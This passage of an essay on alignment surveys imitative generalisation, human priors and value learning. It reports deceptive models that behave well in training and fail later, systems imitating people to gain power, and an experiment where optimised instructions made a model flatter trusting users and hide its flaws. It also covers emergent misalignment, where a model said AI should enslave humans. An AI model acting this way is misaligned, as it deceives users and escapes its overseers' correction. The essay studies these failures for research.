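Daniel Kokotajlo raised a harder objection. Suppose people answer 10,000 questions to train f, which then answers another 100,000. If f gives catastrophic answers at random to one in 100,000 questions, it has a 90 per cent chance of giving none in training and a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one in use. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, agreed that with limited data a deceptive model could behave well in training and still fail some of the time.

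Christiano accepted that random samples guarantee only good average quality, and that developers would need another method for failures too rare to show up in training. One such method is adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a system fail and train it on those. But developers must be able to recognise a failure, and he argued that without the human answers they would not know which behaviour was good. He later said that an image classifier trained with his method would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to fool it.

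The reply seems right about ordinary mistakes such as the snow rule. It is less reassuring for a machine that acts on its conclusions about what people want, because one disastrous answer can outweigh many good ones. Becker-Kahn adds that real questions never come from one fixed distribution. For example, a network might keep track of the date or notice that its developers can no longer change it. Rohin Shah made the related point in his newsletter that a system could imitate human answers only because doing so helps it gain power.

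### When nobody can read the notes

A few pages of notes cannot hold everything a network learns from billions of examples. A person using the notes would do worse than someone who had practised on D for years, and probably worse than a network trained directly on D. Developers would then have a strong reason to use the network.

Christiano's answer was to let Z grow to the size of a library. People would use it with the help of debate or amplification. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. In amplification, AI systems help a person with parts of a hard question. The debaters could quote the few passages that matter for a given question, so nobody would have to read the rest.

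A library with trillions of words would be too long even to write down. Christiano therefore suggested representing it with another network, M, which could produce any part on request. He doubted that plain text would work and preferred a tree, in which each complex idea leads to slightly simpler ones until a person can understand them. The search would then adjust a compact code from which M generates the library, instead of adjusting the library itself.

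About a year later, Christiano wrote that he had generally moved away from this approach. He now thought Z would have to reflect the structure of the network that developers would otherwise have trained on D. That network's parameters are a compressed version of what D contains, so he expected Z to be about the same size as the parameters. He was mainly concerned that people would then need to reason with something very like a network's parameters. He called this really hard, and "maybe in some sense just a reframing of the original problem".

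Barnes had already considered making Z a neural network with written annotations. The annotations might label one part of the network as an ear detector and another as a husky detector. Someone who followed the connections could see whether the husky detector responded to ears, tail and fur or only to snow. People could also leave some steps to the network. For example, a blind person could label photographs using the network's detectors for tails and floppy ears, whereas written instructions would have to explain how to find a tail from pixel brightness.

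But the annotations have to be true. If someone labels the snow detector as a husky detector, people who trust the label will do just as well on D. They can catch the error only by judging whether the network's structure makes sense, and they may not understand the network well enough to do that. Barnes notes that this brings the method close to Microscope AI, a proposal by the researcher Chris Olah. Its users would study what a network has learned and apply that knowledge themselves, without using the network directly.

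In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes described another way for the search to go wrong. Z could tell people to copy the output of a large neural network. Such notes would fit D extremely well, but people would again have to hope that the network generalises properly. The human prior is supposed to penalise notes like these.

In the husky case, if readable notes fit each example only 0.01 nats worse than the network does, they fall 10,000 nats behind over a million examples. To penalise "copy the network" enough to offset this, people would have to give it a prior probability of about one in 10^4343, and nobody can make a meaningful judgement on that scale. Developers could forbid "copy the network" outright, but they would then have to accept less accurate predictions unless the search found readable notes that fit almost exactly as well as the network does.

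Barnes told AXRP that she and her colleagues had nothing in mind "that actually seems like it would work" and only thought the approach was the right sort of direction. She said Christiano was vaguely optimistic.

By December 2021, Christiano was working mainly on a different obstacle: a system might represent the world in concepts quite unlike people's, for example as atoms instead of cats and dogs. He told AXRP that if developers trained such a system to answer questions about cats, it might learn to predict when a person would say there is a cat. He was looking for a training objective that depends on why a system's answers agree with each other, but said the outcome was still "up in the air".

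In the same interview he explained why splitting questions into smaller ones is not enough. People cannot work out the height of the Eiffel Tower by dividing up the question, because someone has to go and look. A network picks up many such facts from its training data, so people who want to check its answers need access to what it learned, which Z was meant to provide.

### Judging a thousand statements at once

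In their April 2022 post *Learning the smooth prior*, Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger examined whether people could still judge the plausibility of Z if a network represented it as a very large collection of statements. Becker-Kahn explains that using such a large Z is fairly easy, because someone labelling one dog needs only the statements about similar dogs. Estimating Prior(Z) is much harder, because it is the probability that every statement in Z is true, and a person can think about only a few statements at a time.

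For example, suppose Z contains 1,000 statements and each has a 99 per cent chance of being true. If they are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. If they are either all true or all false, it is 0.99. The difference in log probability is 10 nats, nearly twice the gap between the two husky rules. People could therefore be right about every statement and still choose the wrong Z, because they misjudged how the statements depend on each other. One statement that is certainly false would also reduce the probability to zero.

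People could judge Z in small groups of related statements if each statement depended on only a few others. Irving's example shows why this condition may fail. Language models can represent sentences as points in a continuous space. Moving in small steps from "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" to "ripe tomatoes are usually red" may produce a sensible sentence at each step. The early steps might just replace "large" with "big", or "looks quite like" with "is closely related to".

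In the "smooth prior" problem, a series of sentences connects two that are practically independent, although each sentence in the series is closely related to its neighbours. There is no natural line between the statements that depend on the first sentence and those that don't, and by taking smaller steps we can find more and more sentences that depend on it.

Becker-Kahn notes that Samuel Bowman and colleagues produced sequences of this kind with a real language model. Most of the sentences were grammatical and similar in topic to their neighbours, but one sequence went straight from "i can't do it" to "i can do it". If Z contained both statements, its probability would be zero. Letting Z attach a probability to each statement could avoid this, but people would then have even more to judge.

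Irving also considered a weaker hope, that people could estimate the probability of a whole set of claims from the probabilities of small groups of them, such as all pairs. Becker-Kahn shows with a four-sided die that pairs are not always enough. The table gives a similar example, with two sets of three claims about the same roll.

| Claims about the roll | Each claim is true | Each pair is true | All three are true |
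|---|---|---|---|
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "1 or 4" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "2 or 3" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

Someone who checked only single claims and pairs could not tell the two sets apart. In a debate about whether Z is plausible, a dishonest debater could present the pairs as evidence for a Z that cannot be true. Similar examples exist for groups of any size. Shah and Irving concluded that researchers would need to know when the shortcut fails, so they could block arguments that exploit it or allow a large enough safety margin.

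Comparing two versions of Z makes the task somewhat easier. If they differ in a single statement, people only have to judge which alternative is more likely, given everything the versions share. They still have to find the shared statements that matter, but they don't have to estimate the probability of the whole library. However, versions that differ in thousands of statements would take a long series of comparisons, and small errors could add up.

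Becker-Kahn asked whether it was time to give up on the method and work on understanding networks directly, and was unsure of the answer. Irving replied that this would not avoid the problem, because a tool that explains a network's statistical knowledge to people also has to simplify how the parts of that knowledge depend on each other. He saw two ways to stay safe. The simplified picture could be close enough to the network's knowledge, or developers could find a way to make the network act only on knowledge that people can interpret.

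### What researchers have tried

Later work has tested one part of the idea, storing what a system learns in readable text. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Caleb Biddulph and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training a language model with flawed rewards. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, while prompt optimisation leaves them unchanged and repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, keeping changes that earn more reward.

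Each of their three tasks rewarded bad behaviour. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint towards a wrong answer, and the model earned reward for following the hint. Another rewarded the model for agreeing with the false beliefs of users who trusted it. In the third, the model built chains of words and then criticised its own work, and it could earn more reward by not admitting flaws.

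When the rewritten instructions led to frequent bad behaviour, they described it openly in a clear majority of cases. In the task with trusting users, the instructions told the model to look for signs that a user followed advice without checking it, and then to confirm whatever that user suspected. Models trained by reinforcement learning revealed such strategies less often in their written reasoning. When Biddulph and colleagues deleted the offending instructions, the bad behaviour decreased and the legitimate improvements generally remained.

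In two of the three tasks, reinforcement learning earned more reward than any set of readable instructions. This fits the worry that people would have to give up some accuracy for notes they can read, although the researchers think better methods could narrow the gap. Some harmless-looking remnants also kept producing a little of the bad behaviour after the main instruction was gone.

A commenter on the study saw big similarities to imitative generalisation, which they called promising in theory but underspecified, and did not know of any empirical work on it. The study lacks two central parts of Christiano's method. Human judgements of plausibility play no part in the search, and a language model removes the bad instructions only after it. A language model also follows the instructions, whereas f would imitate a person following them. This second difference matters because, as Biddulph and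 colleagues warn, optimised instructions may omit a bad habit that the model already has. In an early version of the word task, they found that the model often left out the self-criticism before any training.

The idea of a human prior is also still used in thinking about how to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In *Thinking loosely on how different pictures of scalable oversight fit together*, Africa (2025) pictures a model as having an "alien prior" that methods such as debate push towards the human one, a patch at a time. He assumes for simplicity that a human prior exists.

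A direct test of Christiano's method would need people to judge and use notes on a subject they don't know, and a way to check their final answers. Christiano described a suitable setup on AXRP in 2021, when he proposed testing supervision methods on people who lack knowledge that others have. If the subject were dog breeds, people who can't tell a husky from a malamute could judge the notes and use them to label photographs, and breeders could check the labels.

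## Do language models already contain the human prior?

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Much of that text is about what other people want, as in "She only stayed to be polite" or "He bought the boat on impulse and regretted it by June." Each remark separates what someone wanted from other causes of their behavior, such as good manners or a mistake. A model that can continue such remarks as people would may already contain the human prior. If so, nobody would need to measure that prior piece by piece, or run Christiano's search for notes that people find plausible.

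### Text as a source of labels

The no-free-lunch result for preferences applies to what people write as well as what they do. A model could predict every remark about the boat without treating any of them as evidence of what the buyer wants.

Text helps only if we drop one premise of the result, which is that every observation is behaviour to be explained and none is a true statement about what someone wants. Developers can drop it by treating remarks about wants as labels that are right more often than not. Suppose Dana leaves a party early, and ten other guests say why. Each is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Eight say that she wanted to go home, and two say that she would have liked to stay. The Bayes factor in favour of "wanted to go home" is

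(0.7 / 0.3)^8 × (0.3 / 0.7)^2 ≈ 161

Her departure alone gave a Bayes factor of 1 between any two compatible pairs. The 70 per cent figure is a normative assumption. If it were 30 per cent, the same ten remarks would favour "would have liked to stay" by 161 to one, and no one could tell from further remarks of this kind which figure is right.

Pretraining also changes the argument about simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account of someone's wants and mistakes is complex, but this fails in a language that has a very short name for that account. A pretrained model is close to such a language, although no single designer wrote it. The phrase "what most people would say she wanted" is short, and the model can work out what it implies in a particular case.

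But "the opposite of what most people would say she wanted" is only slightly longer than "what most people would say she wanted". Pretraining may reduce the problem from describing every human bias to choosing the right phrase, but a developer still has to choose it. The shorter phrase also relies on people's judgements, so it brings in any errors that people share.

### Chains of answers from GPT-4

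Experiments can partly answer whether models have absorbed the human prior. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) adapted the chains of learners that psychologists use with people. They told GPT-4 the age of a man chosen at random and asked what age he would reach. They then picked a new age at random between 1 and the answer, and asked again. After enough rounds, the answers should reflect GPT-4's prior over lifespans rather than the starting age.

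Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each topic, including how strongly a protein affects a gene, how often a coin lands heads, and everyday quantities such as the length of poems and the time it takes to bake a cake. GPT-4's priors looked much like those from earlier experiments with people, but they had to compare the two by eye because the human results were available only as graphs.

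GPT-4 differed from people most clearly in its estimates of how long pharaohs reigned. People overestimate these reigns because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt, and GPT-4's estimates were more accurate. A model's prior is therefore not simply a copy of the human one. Historians can check how long a pharaoh reigned, but if a model departed from human judgement about what someone wants, no comparable record would show whether the model's judgement was better.

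The coin results may not reflect a prior at all. GPT-4's chains ended near all heads or all tails, as they would if its prior were that most coins are completely biased. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, point out that a model could produce the same pattern just by repeating the proportion it has seen. If 3 of 10 tosses were heads, such a model predicts 30 heads in 100. The computer then simulates ten tosses of a coin that lands heads 30 per cent of the time, which might give 2 heads or 4. The number of heads keeps drifting until it reaches 0 or 10, and then it can't change. The chance of ending at all heads equals the starting proportion, here 30 per cent. Zhu and Griffiths started their chains at 30, 50 and 70 per cent, so a model that merely repeated proportions would also have ended at both extremes.

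Cui and Yu address this problem by varying the starting point and checking whether the chain ends in the same place. GPT-4o mini failed this test on coins, with results close to what repetition alone would give. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed, but its answers settled around one half rather than at the extremes. All six models they tried passed on lifespans. They did not test the original GPT-4, so its belief about coins remains uncertain.

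The two studies give good evidence that models have absorbed human expectations about some quantities. Neither covered what people want, so this method has produced no direct evidence about the expectations that a preference prior needs.

### Reasons as a guide to preferences

Two experiments from 2026 come closer, because they use what a model has learned about people to predict their choices. They address the problem that options usually differ in many ways at once. A student who chooses Brown University over Penn State may want smaller classes, but the choice also fits a preference for names early in the alphabet. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives conditions under which we can tell from people's choices what caused them. One condition is that no hidden factor affects both the options people see and the ones they prefer. Medical expertise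 is such a factor if it leads people both to ask technical questions and to prefer technical answers. Another condition is that the relevant features occur in every combination. If work questions always receive formal answers, we can't tell from any number of votes whether people liked the formality.

People can rule out alphabetical order as an explanation for someone's choices without needing more data. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tried to get this kind of prior knowledge from a language model. A network represented each option as 4,096 numbers, and a learner had only twenty observed choices from which to infer a weight for each number. The researchers gave a language model pairs of options and asked for reasons to choose either one. The model then condensed these reasons into ten dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas and emotional depth for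 films. The researchers found how each dimension was represented in the 4,096 numbers, so the learner had to infer only ten weights.

They tested this on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. In each study, about 150 people only made choices. The others also saw what the learner had inferred from each choice, such as a liking for emotional films, and could correct it. Some of them could only keep or remove an inference, while the rest could change it on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, on choices the learner had not seen.

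| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten dimensions from the model's reasons, against ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| The ten dimensions with "keep or remove" corrections, against the dimensions alone | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| The ten dimensions with corrections on a five-level scale, against the dimensions alone | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All of these gains are statistically significant, and the small loss is not. However, random directions are easy to beat, because ten of them out of 4,096 capture on average only about a quarter of one per cent of the variation between options, while the model's ten dimensions captured about 15 per cent. Principal component analysis is a harder comparison. This standard method finds the ten directions along which the options differ most, without using any information about people's reasons. The model's dimensions did only as well as this method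 on films, but they did better on dilemmas, which is some evidence that the model contains information about what matters to people.

People also preferred the corrected film profiles to the uncorrected ones, even where "keep or remove" corrections had not made predictions more accurate. So people can prefer a description of their wants that predicts their choices no better. Accurate predictions would not show that a profile is right either. Someone who keeps picking action films on impulse and regrets it afterwards would still get a profile that lists a love of action.

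### What is a model's guess worth?

In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) asked a model for numbers that they could turn directly into a prior. For example, they described a woman of about forty who commutes by train in Switzerland and asked how much she would pay to save an hour of travel. If the answer is 30 francs, a minute is worth half a franc to her, so she would pay 10 francs more only for a train that is at least 20 minutes faster. A Bayesian learner started from such estimates and revised them as it saw the person's choices.

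The study used seven existing datasets and tested the method on 100 people from each. The table shows the percentage of choices that each learner predicted correctly before it had seen any other choice by the same person.

| Choice | Uninformed prior | Model told only about the task | Model also told about the person | Prior fitted to a full survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 70.3 |
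| London travel | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 78.3 |
| Cars, United States | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.1 |
| Electric or petrol car | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 66.0 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.5 |

With information about the person, the model's prior was 5 to 40 points more accurate than the uninformed one. The largest gains somewhat overstate the model's advantage, because the uninformed prior did worse than chance on both travel datasets. Details about the person helped a lot with London travel and beer, but accuracy was 1 to 4 points lower with them on four other datasets. Most of the value came from knowing what people in general care about when they buy a car or choose a train.

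Arcanjo and colleagues also calculated how many people a researcher would have to survey to get a prior as good as the language model's. By log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes, the number was between about 6 and 40. By accuracy, it was at most about 6, except for beer, where it was about 65. The model's knowledge is therefore useful before any data exist, but a small survey gives a better prior.

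That exchange rate applies only to the part of a preference prior that data can supply. All the Bayesian learners in the study assumed that people choose better options more often, which let them infer from choices whether commuters want to arrive sooner or later. The study therefore doesn't test whether a language model could supply this normative assumption, which no survey of choices can provide.

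The model's estimates were also far too confident. Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range for each quantity on the Swiss data, and they had to widen the ranges about sixteenfold before the learner could learn at a reasonable speed. Suppose the model's estimate is 30 francs an hour with a standard deviation of 1, and a noisy observation with a standard deviation of 10 points to 45. The learner's estimate moves only to 30.1. With a prior standard deviation of 16, it moves to 40.8. More observations would eventually correct the narrow prior in this example, but they would never correct misplaced confidence about which choices are mistakes.

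### From one want to another

Choices and surveys also leave out most of what people care about, because most situations never come up. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of Emmanuel Macron's cousin. Hardly anyone has seen how this person reacts to scorpions, but we can be confident they don't want one in their bedroom, because they presumably want to stay healthy.

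De Font-Reaulx proposes that machines should reason in the same way. Bayesian theory of mind, the approach behind the inverse-planning experiments, infers wants from actions. He would extend it to infer wants from other wants. The value of an outcome o is what it is worth in itself, r(o), plus its effect on other outcomes that the person values:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

The sum runs over the other outcomes x, and Impact(o, x) is the change in the expected value of x if o happens. Suppose having the flu is worth −10 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0. She believes that a vaccination would cut her risk from 40 to 10 per cent, so its impact is (−10 × 0.1) − (−10 × 0.4) = 3. If the injection itself is worth −1 to her, being vaccinated is worth 2 overall.

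A learner that had only a reward function might infer that Miriam enjoys being vaccinated. This is the same confusion of means and ends that made a machine stop one step short of its goal in the three-state example. De Font-Reaulx's structure avoids this confusion and can extend to things that have never happened, such as a new kind of catastrophe. The structure requires causal knowledge, and a language model would be a natural source of it, since people have written a great deal about what scorpions and vaccines do.

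The proposal is supported by an argument but no experiment, and it works better in one direction than the other. We can calculate how much Miriam values the vaccination if we know how much she dislikes the flu and what she believes about vaccines. But if we know only that she values it at 2, we can't tell how she values the flu and the injection themselves. She may value them at −10 and −1, or at −5 and +0.5 because the injection comes with a free lunch.

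The formula also can't determine whether she wants something or wants to avoid it. If we reverse the sign of everything she values for its own sake, every other value reverses with it, and all the relations between them still hold. De Font-Reaulx assumes that people act to get what they want, which is the same normative assumption as before. He also leaves open what a machine should do when someone wants to smoke because they falsely believe it is harmless.

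### Stating a prior and learning by it

A model may be able to describe how people reason without learning that way itself. Arcanjo and colleagues compared two uses of the same model. In one, it supplied a prior that a separate Bayesian learner then updated. In the other, it predicted a person's next choice directly from their past choices. Direct prediction was never significantly better, and it was up to 18 percentage points less accurate.

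Text also contains both people's mistakes and their remarks about mistakes, and models learn from both. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports that language models choosing between lotteries, like people, give too much weight to rare events when they read the odds and too little when they learn from experience. One of its experiments tests whether a model favours a fixed sum when it is in the currency most people prefer, even though the two currencies exchange one for one. These biases affect a model's own choices, but the model could still recognise them in someone else, as psychologists do. A direct test would give models stories such as Alice's walk past the doughnut shop and compare their explanations with people's, but none of these studies did that.

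The gap matters most when developers train a model further. Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrate it with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly well beyond that task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model they had trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers on subjects unrelated to code, including the claim that AI should enslave humans.

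The training examples fit at least two hypotheses, "write insecure code" and "be malicious". More examples of insecure code can't separate them, so which one the network learns depends on its own prior, as Christiano feared. If asked what a trainee should learn from these examples, the original model might well favour "write insecure code". But training adjusts the network's parameters to fit the examples without using that answer.

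Wojtowicz and colleagues say that human priors about reasonable inferences do not constrain this process. That seems right about the result, but it doesn't show that the model had no such priors. People who caught a programmer hiding security holes in customers' software would suspect that programmer of malice in other matters too. The model may have learned this association from text, and the extra training may have drawn on it. In that case, a sensible belief about people who write insecure code came to govern the model's own behaviour.

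Developers could try to make training follow the prior stated in a model's output. *From Weights to Words* does this for small models that predict one person's choices, and leaves the training of language models for future work. Other methods still start from an uninformative prior. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, built a system that infers from a few examples which of two answers someone would prefer. Their prior treats every probability of preferring the first answer as equally likely, because data for a more informative prior are hard to collect. They suggest that simulated people or votes among several models might supply such a prior.

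### Matthew Barnett and his critics

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, has often illustrated those risks with machines that grant wishes too literally. In a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, someone trying to rescue their mother from a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and the machine throws her out. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers somewhat more optimistic about avoiding such failures.

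Barnett accepted that MIRI had always expected advanced AI to understand what people value. His claim was about the separate task of producing an explicit function that tells us how good an outcome is. MIRI had called this difficult too, and its researcher Nate Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett argued that anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's, though he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about the answer.

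Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. The hard part, he said, was getting something into a system's preferences rather than its predictions. The complexity of human values makes this harder, because developers would have to instil a complicated goal with a method that is unreliable even for simple goals.

Barnett agreed with a commenter who summarized his side as saying that the goal can now be simple, because a short instruction to call GPT and ask it what is good would be enough. A critic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short, and that nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone would be slow and know little about the decision, while a language model inside the system could follow all of its reasoning.

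Another commenter framed the question much as Armstrong and Mindermann do, asking how complex a goal is for a system that already has a detailed model of the world, and which goal training would then favour. "Do what people want" may have a short description for such a system, but so may "do what earns a good rating from whoever is checking". Both goals earn the same ratings as long as the checkers are never fooled.

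Barnett seems right that a usable description of ordinary human values was easier to get than the old stories suggested. One of the MIRI researchers conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to master language so well so early. But the critics are right that a system can contain this description without acting on it. For example, the model that called for AI to enslave humans could presumably still describe what people think of slavery.

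Yudkowsky also doubted that everyday morality is the right thing to instil. He would prefer goals such as having little impact on the world. People don't have these goals, so they don't display them in their writing. A commenter answered that people write about such goals too, so a model can learn them.

Armstrong claimed that an AI could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, even if it had access to all of Wikipedia. He thought developers would have to give the AI something like people's empathy machinery. Pretraining may have partly done this, because a model can better predict what people write about each other if it can interpret people as they interpret each other.

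But people write from different points of view. A friend of the man with the boat calls the purchase an impulse he regretted. A strict economist might argue that he wanted a boat at that price and later changed his mind, and a cynic might say he wanted to impress the neighbours. A good language model can continue all three accounts, but predicting each writer correctly does not show which account to believe.
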